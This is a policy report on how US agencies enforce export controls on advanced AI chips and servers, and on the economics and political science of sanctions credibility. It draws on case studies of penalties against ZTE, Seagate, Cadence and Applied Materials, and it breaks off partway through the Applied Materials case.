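# Enforcement capacity of export-control agencies and the credibility of sanctions on advanced technology

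## How export controls are enforced

An export control is a law that requires a seller to get government permission, usually a licence, before sending certain goods, software or technical know-how abroad. Export controls cover weapons and "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. In October 2022 the United States extended its dual-use controls to the advanced chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and to some of the machines that make those chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the dual-use rules, grants or refuses licences, and investigates violations. The rules are called the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), and BIS gets its powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). The EAR still apply to an item after it leaves the United States, so a resale from Singapore to China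 can violate them just as a shipment from California can.

An export control changes behaviour only if people expect to be punished for violating it. The credibility of that threat depends partly on enforcement capacity, meaning the money, staff, data, legal powers and procedures an agency uses to detect, prove and punish violations. It also depends on whether political leaders want violators punished.

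Financial sanctions are a separate tool, run by a separate agency. *Statement of Eun Young Choi* (Choi, 2024), Justice Department testimony to a Senate subcommittee, explains that the President imposes most of them under an emergency-powers statute and that the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) administers them by blocking assets and restricting trade. Export controls apply to items and depend on where they are going, while financial sanctions target a person, company or country and can freeze a bank account even when no American product is involved. Below, "sanctions" refers to both when discussing threats to cut someone off or punish them.

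### From the sale to the shipment

A US manufacturer might sell an AI server, a computer built around several high-end chips, to a data-centre company in Malaysia. Whether the sale needs a licence usually depends on four facts set out in the National Law Review: what the item is, which country it is going to, who the buyer and other parties are, and what the buyer will do with it.

The manufacturer first classifies the server against the US control list. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) confirm that the most powerful AI chips fall under entry 3A090.a and that a server containing them falls under 4A090.a or a related entry. Building the server in Taiwan would not exempt it, because the foreign direct product rule extends US controls to goods made abroad with US technology or tools. A foreign-made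 chip covered by that rule remains covered when installed in a foreign-made server.

Licensing also depends on the destination. Since 19 November 2026, these servers have needed a licence for Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The US government sees a raised risk of diversion there, meaning that the goods pass to a prohibited user or use. A buyer with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States is exempt if the parties meet monthly reporting conditions.

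The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters in May that a firm with a Chinese parent needs a licence for such servers wherever it operates. A January rule in the Federal Register (2026) kept a presumption that BIS will refuse the licence when the firm is in a third country such as Malaysia. Yet the same rule allows case-by-case review of some chips, including Nvidia's H200, when they go from the United States to China itself and the applicant meets certain conditions.

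If a licence is necessary, the application goes to Export Administration, the licensing side of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Partner agencies and analysts from BIS's separate enforcement side, Export Enforcement, also take part in the review. BIS processed about 30,500 applications in 2025, taking 62 days on average, according to its *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025.

Whether or not a sale is licensed, the manufacturer should screen the buyer. BIS encourages sellers to check names against the Consolidated Screening List and requires them to follow its "Know Your Customer" guidance, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Due Diligence Measures Highlighted in BIS Guidance* explains. A data centre's refusal to say enough about its own customers is a red flag that the seller must resolve before shipping. The first person to enforce the control is often a compliance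 employee at the seller, who may lack the necessary expertise. When BIS fined the German engineering group Bosch in June 2026, it found that the firm's small US export-control team "did not have sufficient expertise or resources" to deal with a new version of the foreign direct product rule, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026).

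Sellers must check several lists, including the Entity List, which names foreign parties that may not receive items subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) without a licence that BIS usually refuses. The End-User Review Committee decides who goes on it. Commerce chairs the committee, and State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury have seats. Under the EAR's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, a majority can add a name but only a unanimous vote can remove one, and the committee must vote within 30 days unless all members agree to wait. An agency that loses can appeal through two higher boards and finally to the President, who can add or remove a name even if the agencies disagree. The committee can list a party for conduct against US national security or foreign policy interests without proving a violation.

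Agents can still stop the server at the border. BIS counted 705 detentions and 232 seizures of goods in fiscal 2025.

### Checking what arrives

An end-use check is a visit by officials to confirm who has an item and what they are doing with it. It can take place before the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides on a licence or after the goods have shipped. Of the 1,840 checks that BIS completed in fiscal 2025, only 54 took place before a licensing decision. Export control officers carried out about 88% of the 1,840 checks. These officers are BIS special agents posted abroad, in eleven positions in places such as Dubai, Hong Kong, Singapore and Taipei, according to the bureau's *Export Control Officer (ECO) Program*.

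The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) traced the procedure for goods at risk of reaching Russia and Belarus. An analyst searches shipping records, licences and intelligence for risky transactions and proposes a check. The analyst then notifies the foreign government, the company or both. An officer visits, looks for the item, collects evidence and recommends one of three ratings:

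- Favourable: the buyer is using the item as the licence and the rules allow.
- Unfavourable: there are signs of diversion or another violation.
- Unverified: the officer could not finish the check, perhaps because the buyer refused access or had no office at its stated address.

A supervisor decides the rating. If it is unfavourable, the analyst must open an investigative lead and put the parties on an internal watch list, which leads to closer screening of later licence applications. If it is unverified, the parties go on the watch list and may also go on a public Unverified List.

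The auditors found lapses at this last step. Of 676 checks in fiscal 2022 and 2023, 38 ended unfavourably and 94 unverified. Seven of the 38 had no lead attached. Analysts never added 15 of the 94 to the watch list, and the longest delay in adding an entry was 706 days after the check closed. BIS blamed its workload at the height of the Russia sanctions.

The auditors also stressed that checks cover less than 1% of exported items each year. Most exports are harmless, so the low coverage matters less than whether the checks go to the right places. Targeting was the more serious weakness. Analysts sifted millions of records by hand in spreadsheets, and most of the analysts interviewed did not know or did not use the bureau's main targeting guidelines. Checks on AI servers have a further problem, because the buyer may know that the visit is coming, and a favourable rating is evidence only of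 where the machine was that day.

### From a lead to a penalty

A lead goes to the special agents of BIS's Office of Export Enforcement, who decide whether there is a case. ECRA lets them subpoena records, work undercover, search and seize goods, carry firearms and make arrests. They cannot prosecute anyone, so for a criminal case they need the Justice Department, where a section of the National Security Division works with local US attorneys.

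Homeland Security Investigations, part of the Department of Homeland Security, and the FBI also investigate export violations. Homeland Security Investigations concentrates on intercepting goods. The FBI takes cases linked to foreign intelligence and has attachés abroad who work with local police. Since February 2023, BIS and the Justice Department have jointly led a Disruptive Technology Strike Force, which puts agents and prosecutors from these agencies in the same local teams. There were fifteen teams by the time Choi testified. OFAC can add its own penalty if the conduct also violates financial sanctions.

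Enforcement is slow. According to the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General, a case generally takes four to five years from opening to closure, and the Bureau of Industry and Security had closed only seven of the 290 cases on Russia or Belarus that it opened during the audit period. At that pace, the maker of an illegally exported AI server would be penalized when its chips were well out of date.

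An investigation can end with no action at all. Otherwise the main outcomes are these, with the Bureau of Industry and Security's counts for fiscal 2025:

| Outcome | Effect | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Warning letter | Describes the apparent violation and urges compliance, without a fine | 455 |
| Civil (administrative) action | Usually a fine, sometimes with audits, training or a loss of export privileges | 53 |
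| Criminal conviction | Prison, fines and forfeiture of property | 65 |
| Denial order after a conviction | Bars the offender from trade in items under the EAR for up to ten years | 29 |

The convictions are a poor measure of how well BIS protects advanced technology, because the cases include gun smuggling to Mexico, a ring that shipped stolen vehicles, and a heroin and fentanyl conspiracy that used drones.

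A civil case formally begins with a charging letter. BIS often shows the company a draft first and invites it to settle. If the company refuses, the final letter may contain more charges than the draft, according to the Export Administration Regulations' *Supplement No. 1 to Part 766*, and the case can go to an administrative law judge. That gives companies a strong reason to settle. For milder cases, BIS can impose a suspended denial order instead of a fine. The order takes effect only if the company fails to meet conditions such as training its staff.

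A denial order in force is much harsher than most fines. It bars its target from every transaction in items subject to the EAR, and anyone who joins the target in such a transaction also breaks the law. BIS can quickly issue a temporary denial order when a violation is under way or about to happen. The assistant secretary in charge of enforcement can sign one without hearing from the target. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Penalties*, a temporary order lasts up to 180 days and can be renewed, for up to a year at a time if violations keep recurring.

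### Intent and the size of the fine

Civil liability under the EAR is mostly strict, meaning BIS has to show that the violation happened but not that the company meant to break the law. This is based on the wording of ECRA's *Penalties* section in the U.S. Code, which attaches civil fines to "each violation" without mentioning the offender's state of mind, but applies criminal penalties only to a person who acts "willfully". Prosecutors must therefore prove intent beyond reasonable doubt. The penalty guidelines describe willful conduct as a decision to act knowing that the act would break US law.

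A company can be fined for misreading the law. In February 2026 the toolmaker Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million after its compliance staff, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), applied a test from customs law that is not in the Export Administration Regulations. In practice, BIS often responds less severely than the law allows. Its guidelines suggest no action or a warning letter for many good-faith misreadings and careless errors, and a stronger response if the company concealed the violation or senior managers knew about it.

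Strict liability also has gaps, because some offences require knowledge, such as handling an item that one knows was exported illegally. Controls that depend on the end use often require it too. However, BIS does not always have to prove actual knowledge. In its 2025 case against Cadence Design Systems, which makes chip-design software, it alleged that the firm had "reason to know" that its customer was an alias of a Chinese military university on the Entity List. Strict liability is most effective against a seller who ships a controlled server to a controlled country without a licence, and less effective further down the supply chain.

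BIS fined Bosch about $36 million, while the Justice Department declined to bring charges, citing the company's voluntary self-disclosure, cooperation and prompt improvements to its compliance. A voluntary self-disclosure is a company's own report of a possible violation, and it normally lowers the penalty. The engineering firm Exyte, which also self-disclosed, paid $1.5 million in January 2026, against a statutory maximum of more than $5 million, according to Mondaq (2026). A company that finds a significant violation and chooses not to report it risks a heavier penalty for that choice.

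The criminal maximum is a $1 million fine per violation and, for individuals, 20 years in prison. A convicted offender also forfeits the goods and the proceeds. As of August 2026, the civil maximum is $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater (Code of Federal Regulations, *Adjustments for inflation to civil monetary penalties*). ECRA sets the fixed amount at $300,000, which the government normally adjusts for inflation every January. Vought (2026) told federal agencies in *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026* that there would be no adjustment that year because a government shutdown had prevented the collection of the October 2025 price data that the formula needs.

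The fixed maximum of $374,474 hardly matters for AI servers, because the civil fine can instead reach twice the transaction value, which is higher for any sale above $187,237. A $2 million shipment carries a possible civil fine of $4 million. The Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls* reports that David Peters, who runs enforcement at BIS, still considers the ceilings too low to deter violations and has contrasted the fixed sum with the $1.2 million per violation available under the law on military exports.

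### Who has to believe the threat

The exporting firm is the easiest party to threaten because it has assets and employees within reach of US courts, needs future licences, and faces strict liability.

A middleman may be a reseller, a freight forwarder or a shell company with a rented address. ECRA covers people who finance, store, forward or conceal goods when they know of a violation, and the matching prohibition in the EAR also applies to people outside the United States (Wiley Rein, *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Guidance*, 2025). But a shell company has little to lose from a fine, and its owners can replace it. The threat of prison might deter them, but only if they live or travel where police will arrest them. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of servers to China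 through cut-out companies in Southeast Asia.

American police usually can't reach foreign buyers, but the US government can threaten to restrict their supply of American technology through the Entity List or a denial order. That threat works best on companies that still buy the technology openly, because a company that is already on the list and gets its servers from smugglers has much less to lose.

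Foreign governments matter because the middlemen operate on their territory and because BIS officers need their cooperation to schedule end-use checks. The United States has offered some of them trade agreements that include commitments to align their controls with American ones and to coordinate on enforcement. With the November 2026 rule, the Commerce Department also warned that it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion and might respond with import restrictions and Entity List designations, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

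## What makes a sanctions threat believable

Economists describe a company that could sell an AI server illegally as weighing the profit against a penalty it may never face. Political scientists describe a government's response to a threat of sanctions in much the same way. Both accounts apply when a government has to enforce sanctions against its own companies.

### When breaking the rule pays

The economic theory comes from Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968. Becker assumed that people break the law when they expect to gain more from it than from the best lawful use of their time and money. Suppose that an offence brings in income Y, that the probability of conviction is p, and that the punishment costs the offender the equivalent of f in money. The expected value of the offence is then

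p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y),

where U is how much the offender values a given sum. For someone who cares only about the average result, this reduces to a simple rule: the threat deters if p × f is larger than the extra profit from breaking the law.

Suppose a manufacturer would make a 40% profit on a forbidden $1 million sale, and the maximum civil fine is twice the value of the transaction. The profit is $400,000 and the fine is $2 million, so the threat deters the sale only if the chance of punishment is above 20%.

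That figure assumes that the servers would otherwise go unsold. If a lawful buyer would take them at a 30% profit, the illegal sale adds only $100,000, and any chance of punishment above 5% is enough to deter it. A manufacturer with a queue of lawful customers therefore has much less reason to cheat than one with unsold stock.

Smuggling can be far more profitable. Someone who buys servers for $1 million and resells them in China for $2 million makes a $1 million profit. If investigators can document only the purchase, the maximum fine is still $2 million and the threshold rises to 50%. If they can prove the resale and base the fine on it, the maximum rises to $4 million and the threshold falls to 25%.

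Delay also weakens the threat, because a fine due in several years costs less than one due today. For a company that discounts the future at 10% a year, a $2 million fine due in five years, roughly the length of a slow export case, is equivalent to about $1.24 million now. Delay also gives the owners of a shell company time to move the profit elsewhere. If they leave only $100,000 in the company, it can lose no more than that, even if the law allows a larger fine.

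| Offender in a $1 million sale | Gain | Penalty in today's money | Chance of punishment needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer, fined at once | $400,000 | $2 million | Above 20% |
| Manufacturer, fined after five years | $400,000 | $1.24 million | Above 32% |
| Smuggler, fined at once | $1 million | $2 million | Above 50% |
| Smuggler, fined after five years | $1 million | $1.24 million | Above 81% |
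| Shell company with $100,000 | $400,000 | $100,000 | Even certainty is too little |

These are all best cases for the government, because they use the maximum fine. If the manufacturer expected to pay a quarter of the maximum, the 20% in the first row would become 80%.

The risk of prison changes the incentives for the owner of a shell company. Becker measured the loss from a prison sentence as the earnings a prisoner gives up plus the value of the lost freedom and consumption. The owner bears these losses personally and can't avoid them by abandoning a company with no assets.

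### Certainty and severity

In the simple rule, doubling the chance of punishment has the same effect as doubling the punishment. But catching more offenders requires paying for more agents, analysts and prosecutors, while raising a fine costs the government almost nothing. Becker thought this explained why many governments had combined small police forces with savage punishments, and why politicians are always tempted to do so. If offenders cared only about the average result, the cheapest policy would be to impose an enormous fine very rarely.

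Real offenders seem to respond more to the certainty of punishment than to its severity. Becker called this a common view among people with judicial experience, and cited two 1960s studies, by Smigel and by Ehrlich, that used US state data on seven serious crimes, from car theft to murder. Higher conviction rates and heavier punishments both went with less crime, and conviction rates usually had the larger effect. In Becker's model, this means that offenders like risk: they would rather face a small chance of a heavy sentence than a large chance of a light one when the average punishment is the same.

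The evidence that certainty of punishment deters more than severity may not carry over to companies. The old studies found correlations in data on ordinary felonies, and a smuggler probably resembles a car thief more than a listed manufacturer does. Under the same model, offenders who dislike risk respond more to severity. A manufacturer with shareholders, lenders and export licences to protect may well fear one ruinous penalty more than several modest ones. The evidence on certainty therefore supports catching more smugglers more strongly than it counts against large corporate fines.

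### Bargaining over a threat

In research on sanctions, the "sender" is the government that makes a threat and the "target" is the government it wants to influence. Most theories share the same basic game, which Drezner (2003) sets out in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*. The sender makes a demand and threatens to cut off trade. The target gives in or refuses. If it refuses, the sender must either back down or impose the sanctions, which hurt both sides.

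If both sides had full information and could split the disputed demand in any proportion, nobody would impose sanctions. A sender unwilling to act would make no threat, and a target facing a real threat would give in at once to avoid the harm. To explain why sanctions happen anyway, Drezner borrows three explanations from James Fearon's work on the causes of war. Governments may hide how much pain they can bear, because looking stubborn gets them a better deal. They may be unable to convince each other that they will keep a bargain, or the dispute may not allow a compromise.

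Drezner's own model combines the last two problems. Rivals that expect more conflict fear that conceding now will weaken them later, so sanctions between them tend to end in a long deadlock. The dispute between the United States and China over advanced chips closely resembles this.

The target's choice resembles the smuggler's, except that the threat has to come with a promise of relief. Suppose that sanctions would cost the target $10 billion and that giving in would cost it $4 billion. If the target expects an 80% chance of sanctions when it refuses and a 20% chance when it complies, complying saves it $6 billion on average, which is more than the cost of giving in. If it still expects an 80% chance when it refuses but a 50% chance when it complies, complying saves it only $3 billion on average, and it should refuse. Eaton and Engers (1992), in *Sanctions*, found in a formal model that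 a threat can be enough by itself, even when the sanctions would hurt both sides, if the sanctions depend on what the target does next.

Cebul and co-authors note that an earlier review of 15 prominent cases of US coercive diplomacy found no complete successes, even though American power and resolve ought to make American threats credible. Weak assurances may help to explain this. Many of those cases involved military force, so they are only a loose guide to trade restrictions. But the Entity List has a similar weakness, since a listed company that changes its behavior can't count on being removed when removal takes a unanimous vote.

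Peterson's (2013) study of American threats, *Sending a Message*, found that targets also adjust their expectations to how the United States treated other states that resisted. If the United States backs down against one state, the next has more reason to hold out. Kleinberg's dissertation, *Reputations in economic coercion*, makes a similar argument about a sender's record of carrying out its threats.

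Todd Sechser, a political scientist who studies threats, found instead that following through does little for a government's reputation and has considerable drawbacks, according to the University of Virginia. His research is mainly about military threats, which may partly explain why his conclusion differs. Another possible explanation is that a government that carries out every threat also looks likely to make further demands, which makes its promises of relief harder to believe.

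### What the record of past threats leaves out

Successful sanctions threats can easily leave no public record, because the target has no wish to advertise that it gave in and the sender may not want to embarrass an ally. Only five of the 116 cases in the standard collection, by Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott, ended with a threat. The collection put the success rate between 1900 and 1990 at 34%, and for years most scholars thought that sanctions rarely worked. In Lacy and Niou's model, sanctions that are likely to work succeed when threatened, so governments mostly impose the ones that are unlikely to work.

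To get round this, Drezner looked at disputes in which US law requires officials to make their threats openly. He combined existing data on 195 American attempts to change other countries' trade barriers, labour standards and environmental rules. An attempt counted as a success if the target made a significant concession and carried it out.

| Subject of dispute | Threat only: cases | Threat only: success | Sanctions imposed: cases | Sanctions imposed: success |
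|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade barriers | 71 | 56% | 15 | 33% |
| Labour standards | 26 | 58% | 7 | 0% |
| Environmental rules | 38 | 92% | 38 | 53% |
| All | 135 | 67% | 60 | 42% |

The overall difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, although the difference for trade barriers alone narrowly misses even a lenient test of significance. Some of the environmental disputes in which sanctions worked only after they were imposed also support the theory, because the target gave in within days, once it saw that the United States was not bluffing. However, these disputes were about matters such as fishing rules and import barriers, and a government will concede much less readily on technology it considers vital to its military.

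A larger dataset, known as TIES, also covers security disputes. *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) describes the dataset, which contains 1,412 cases. Researchers searched news archives for possible cases and summarized each one, and coders then recorded who threatened what and how it ended. The senders imposed sanctions in 845 cases and only threatened them in the other 567.

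The success rate depends heavily on the definition of success. If success means that the target at least partly gave in, sanctions succeeded in 27% of all cases, or 38% of those with a known outcome. Counting negotiated settlements as successes raises these figures to 41% and 56%. On that broader definition there were 576 successes, 262 of them at the threat stage. The success rate was about 46% in cases that ended with a threat and 37% in those where the sender imposed sanctions. Drezner also found a higher success rate for threats, but the gap was much larger.

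The most important limit of TIES for export controls is that it leaves out standing threats, such as the permanent American threat to punish any state that sponsors terrorism, as Morgan and colleagues note in a footnote. Most countries would not have done the forbidden thing anyway, so counting each of them as a success would make threats look far more effective than they are. An export control is mostly a standing threat, since it applies to every seller all the time. The best-known statistics on sanctions are therefore of little use in judging how well export controls work.

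The bias can also run in the opposite direction. As Drezner notes, a government may keep quiet when it expects a threat to fail, and such failures never enter the data either. Counts of penalties against companies are just as ambiguous. They omit both the sales manager who turns down a suspicious order and the smuggler whom nobody catches, so a year with few penalties might mean that companies obeyed the law or that the agency wasn't looking for violations.

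### When the sender's own companies want to keep trading

To impose sanctions, the sender has to make its own companies stop selling, and they may have good reason to carry on. The basic bargaining game leaves this out by treating the sender as a single actor that can stop trade at will. In *When Are Sanctions Effective?*, Bapat and Kwon (2014) use a game-theoretic model that assumes the sender decides separately whether to impose sanctions and whether to enforce them against its own firms. They find that senders often have reason not to enforce, because lost trade hurts those firms, even though weak enforcement makes the sanctions less likely to work.

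An example simpler than their full model shows the dilemma. Suppose that a concession is worth $10 billion to the sender, and that strict enforcement would raise the chance of winning it from 10% to 40%. Enforcement is worth $3 billion on average. If it would cost the sender's companies $2 billion in lost business, the government should enforce. If it would cost them $5 billion, the government does better to leave the sanctions unenforced. The target can make the same calculation and, in the second case, has little reason to give in.

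The more a target buys from the sender's companies, the more a cut-off hurts the target, and the more revenue those companies lose. A country that supplies most of another's AI chips can make a frightening threat, but carrying it out would be expensive for its own companies. Once those companies have lost the market, enforcing the controls costs little, but by then the target has found other suppliers.

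A sanctioning country's companies lose most when foreign competitors take over their customers. This gives the United States a reason to seek matching controls from its allies and to apply the foreign direct product rule to goods made abroad. In the TIES dataset, 51% of sanctions by several countries together succeeded, compared with 31% of those by one country. That fits the argument but doesn't prove it, because governments may be more willing to join sanctions that already look likely to succeed.

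In the model, a threat can also lose credibility even if the agency behind it is competent. If the target believes that the sender's companies will persuade their government to ignore violations, hiring more inspectors won't make the threat more credible.

### Many small fines or a few huge ones

The US Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, has tried both of Becker's options, making punishment more certain and making it more severe. Early and Preble (2020), in *Going Fishing versus Hunting Whales*, traced its shift from the first to the second using a commercial website's list of its enforcement actions. Under President George W. Bush, OFAC went "fishing" and caught many small violators. It turned to "whale-hunting" under President Barack Obama, imposing huge fines on a few large violators, especially banks.

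Early and Preble, in a summary of this research that runs to 2018, count an average of 90 enforcement actions a year from 2003 to 2008 and 20 a year from 2009 to 2016. The average fine rose from $2.6 million under Bush to $139 million under Obama for foreign firms, and from about $32,000 to $2.3 million for American firms.

Congress made this possible in 2007 by raising the maximum penalty for each violation to $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. A bank that had processed thousands of forbidden payments could now owe an enormous sum. Early and Preble argue that the Bush administration's growing focus on Iran rather than Cuba led to the new law, which the Obama administration then used.

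OFAC has moved toward fewer but larger penalties, according to figures from CNAS (2019), a think tank in Washington. It took 153 actions against companies in 2003 and seven in 2018, while the average penalty rose from $22,858 to about $8.2 million. If the number of violations stayed the same, the chance of a penalty fell to about a twentieth of its old level while the average penalty grew about 360-fold. On that assumption, the threat became about 16 times stronger for a company that considers only the average penalty per violation.

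That calculation is misleading for a small trading company, because it was never going to pay $8 million and its own chance of punishment had fallen sharply. Whale-hunting deters small firms only if the penalties on large ones frighten them. Preble and Early make the case for this effect in a newer study of 207 firms, which *How the U.S. Secures Broad Compliance with Little Action* (Olson, 2026) describes. They argue that people overestimate dangers they can easily recall, and that a vivid enough penalty makes people neglect how unlikely it is.

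High-profile American firms in the study paid about six times as much in fines on average as low-profile ones, and high-profile foreign firms about 18 times as much. They also attracted more attention. Berkshire Hathaway's $4.1 million fine led to over a hundred more news reports than a $5.9 million fine on the little-known Generali Global Assistance. But well-known companies may pay more because they do larger deals. Olson also points out that the study didn't test whether other firms changed their behaviour, which matters most for deterrence.

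Portela (2021), in *Article Review 147*, praises the earlier research but notes that it contains no regressions or case studies, and that scholars still know very little about how governments enforce sanctions. That research does show that an agency's enforcement, and so the threat it poses, can change quickly with the people in charge, even when its legal powers stay much the same. In the first two years of Donald Trump's first term, average penalties were 71% lower than under Obama, and foreign firms' share of enforcement actions rose from about a fifth to 43%. Early and Preble tentatively link this to Trump's wish to reduce the regulatory burden on American companies.

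### Being able to enforce and being willing to

The probability of punishment in Becker's rule depends on whether an agency has the capacity to detect and prove a violation, and on whether officials then decide to punish it, which is largely a matter of political will.

Suppose an agency detects half of all violations, can prove 80% of those, and punishes half of the ones it can prove. The overall chance of punishment is 20%, the manufacturer's threshold in the first example. If political leaders instead let nine out of ten provable cases go unpunished, the chance drops to 4%. Even perfect detection and proof would raise it only to 10%. An agency that detects only one violation in twenty can punish at most 5% of violations, even if it punishes everyone it catches.

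An agency's ability to enforce sanctions and its government's will to do so are hard to separate in practice. Budgets are political decisions, so a government that doesn't want enforcement can leave its agency short of staff. An agency that can't afford a long trial may settle for a small penalty and look timid. Companies and foreign governments see only the result. A smuggler who gets away with it learns that the risk is low, whether the agents missed the shipment or their superiors dropped the case.

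Individual cases can show better than totals whether enforcement failed for lack of capacity or lack of will. If investigators never learned of a shipment, or learned of it too late to prove anything, the likely problem is capacity. If officials had the evidence and the legal power but still held back, or gave up a control in exchange for a trade concession, the problem is will, and hiring more agents would not have solved it.

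## Penalties on companies, from ZTE to Applied Materials

ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment, is the best-known large company that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has barred from receiving US exports through a denial order. By 2018 BIS had the evidence, the legal power and a guilty plea, so it had the capacity to act. But President Donald Trump intervened, and BIS lifted the order after three months. BIS has since punished large Western companies mainly with fines, which it says have risen steeply.

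### ZTE's shipments and the 2017 settlement

The investigation followed a March 2012 Reuters report that ZTE had sold Iran's main telecoms company a surveillance system that included American hardware and software. ZTE paused its shipments to Iran, then resumed them in 2014 through another company while US agents were still investigating. Its staff deleted records and misled the company's own lawyers and accountants. By early 2016 ZTE had sent Iran about $32 million of American goods without licences. BIS also counted 283 shipments of controlled goods to North Korea.

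In March 2016 BIS put ZTE on the Entity List and published two internal company documents, one of which explained how to use other firms to hide sales to embargoed countries. About two weeks later it issued a temporary licence that let ZTE go on buying American parts, and it kept renewing it while ZTE cooperated. The threat of losing those parts was enough to make ZTE settle.

In March 2017 ZTE agreed to plead guilty and accepted penalties of $1.19 billion, divided among BIS, the Justice Department and the Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC. BIS suspended $300 million of its share, which left ZTE $892 million to pay, about 28 times the value of the goods sent to Iran. BIS also imposed a seven-year denial order but suspended it on condition that ZTE kept to the terms.

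BIS can activate a suspended denial order over a new violation without spending four or five years on another case, because the company has already accepted the order.

### The 2018 denial order and its reversal

The new violation was minor compared with the original scheme. ZTE had assured BIS in two letters that it was disciplining 35 employees with reprimands and smaller bonuses. In early 2018 it admitted that it had not sent the reprimands and had paid nearly all 35 their full bonuses. On 15 April BIS activated the denial order because of these false statements.

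ZTE could no longer buy American chips, software or technical support, and it had no quick substitute for many of them. On 9 May, less than four weeks later, it announced that its main operations had ceased. Some of its suppliers also suffered. Acacia Communications, an American maker of optical components, had earned about 30% of its 2017 revenue from ZTE, and its shares fell by roughly a third in a day.

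On 13 May Trump wrote on Twitter that he was working with President Xi Jinping to get ZTE back into business quickly, because too many people in China were losing their jobs. The next day he added that ZTE bought many of its parts from American companies, and linked the case to the trade deal he was negotiating with China.

In a replacement settlement in June, ZTE agreed to pay another $1 billion and to put $400 million in escrow, which it would lose if it broke the terms. It also had to replace its board and senior managers and pay for a compliance team chosen by BIS. A new ten-year denial order, again suspended, replaced the old one. BIS lifted the ban on 13 July, after ZTE had deposited the escrow money.

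Members of both parties in Congress objected. On 18 June the Senate voted 85 to 10 for a version of the annual defence bill that would have overruled the President and restored the ban. The House version had no such clause, and negotiators left it out of the final bill after the White House lobbied against it. The law passed in August limited federal purchases of ZTE's equipment but did not restore the ban. It also included the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), which gave BIS's powers a permanent legal basis.

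The denial order, imposed over false statements about bonuses, was strong enough to stop ZTE, a company with about $17 billion in annual revenue. President Trump was unwilling to accept the consequences. In Bapat and Kwon's model of sanctions, a government holds back when enforcement hurts its own firms, and Trump did mention American suppliers. But he also wanted a trade deal, and the model does not cover a leader who gives up a penalty in exchange for something unrelated.

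Despite the reversal, ZTE lost about $1 billion in 2018, after making a profit the year before, and few managers would choose to repeat its experience. The Chinese government had more reason for encouragement, because it had seen that an appeal to the President could undo the enforcing agency's decision.

In October 2018 BIS put Fujian Jinhua, a state-backed Chinese maker of memory chips, on the Entity List. American toolmakers withdrew their engineers and its planned production stalled, but Trump did not intervene as he had for ZTE. The threat of a cut-off is probably most credible against companies like Jinhua, which matter less to trade talks and to American suppliers.

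### Hard drives for Huawei

Seagate, an American maker of hard drives, was the next company to receive a very large penalty. In August 2020 BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to cover many more foreign-made goods sold to Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. Seagate's two main competitors stopped selling drives to Huawei, but Seagate continued until September 2021 and became Huawei's only supplier. In April 2023 Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for shipping Huawei over $1.1 billion worth of drives. Claims Journal (2025) notes that penalties of $1 billion or more for export violations would be rare.

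Seagate had argued that its Asian-made drives fell outside the rule. It considered only the equipment used in the last stage of manufacturing, whereas BIS held that the rule covered essential equipment used at any stage. Seagate's competitors evidently saw the risk and lost sales by being cautious.

Seagate's fine was roughly 14% of the maximum, which was twice the value of the sales, or about $2.2 billion. BIS estimated that the fine was more than double Seagate's net profit on the drives. A fine that size would deter a company that cared only about profit only if the company put its chance of being punished at nearly 50% or higher. BIS also let Seagate pay in quarterly instalments of $15 million over five years, which reduces the fine's present value to about $236 million at a 10% discount rate. A suspended five-year denial order gave Seagate another reason to keep paying.

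### Design tools for a military university

Cadence Design Systems, which sells software and hardware for designing chips, broke a straightforward rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put China's National University of Defense Technology on the Entity List in February 2015, but Cadence kept selling to it under the name of a supposed customer called Central South CAD Center. The equipment went to the university's campus, and the two organisations shared staff, according to BIS's *News and Updates* (2026). Cadence admitted that employees of its Chinese subsidiary had knowingly transferred the technology.

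These sales were worth about $45.3 million and ran from September 2015 to September 2020. Cadence eventually froze the account because of its link to the university. It then agreed to transfer the contracts to Phytium, another Chinese company with close ties to the university. This transfer led to two more violations.

In July 2025, nearly ten years after the first sale, BIS fined Cadence $95 million. The fine could slightly exceed twice the value of the sales because the fixed maximum applies to small transactions. Cadence also agreed to plead guilty to a criminal charge, and its agreement with the Justice Department included $45 million in forfeitures. BIS did not mention a suspended denial order in its announcement.

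The delay mattered more in Cadence's case than in Seagate's. By the time Cadence paid, the university had used the company's tools for years, and the fine could not undo what the university's engineers had designed or learned with them.

### Chip tools for SMIC, by way of South Korea

Applied Materials, a Californian company that makes chipmaking machines, had long supplied Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest chipmaker. In September 2020 BIS told Applied Materials by letter that certain sales to SMIC needed a licence, because of the risk that the Chinese military would benefit. BIS added SMIC to the Entity List that December.

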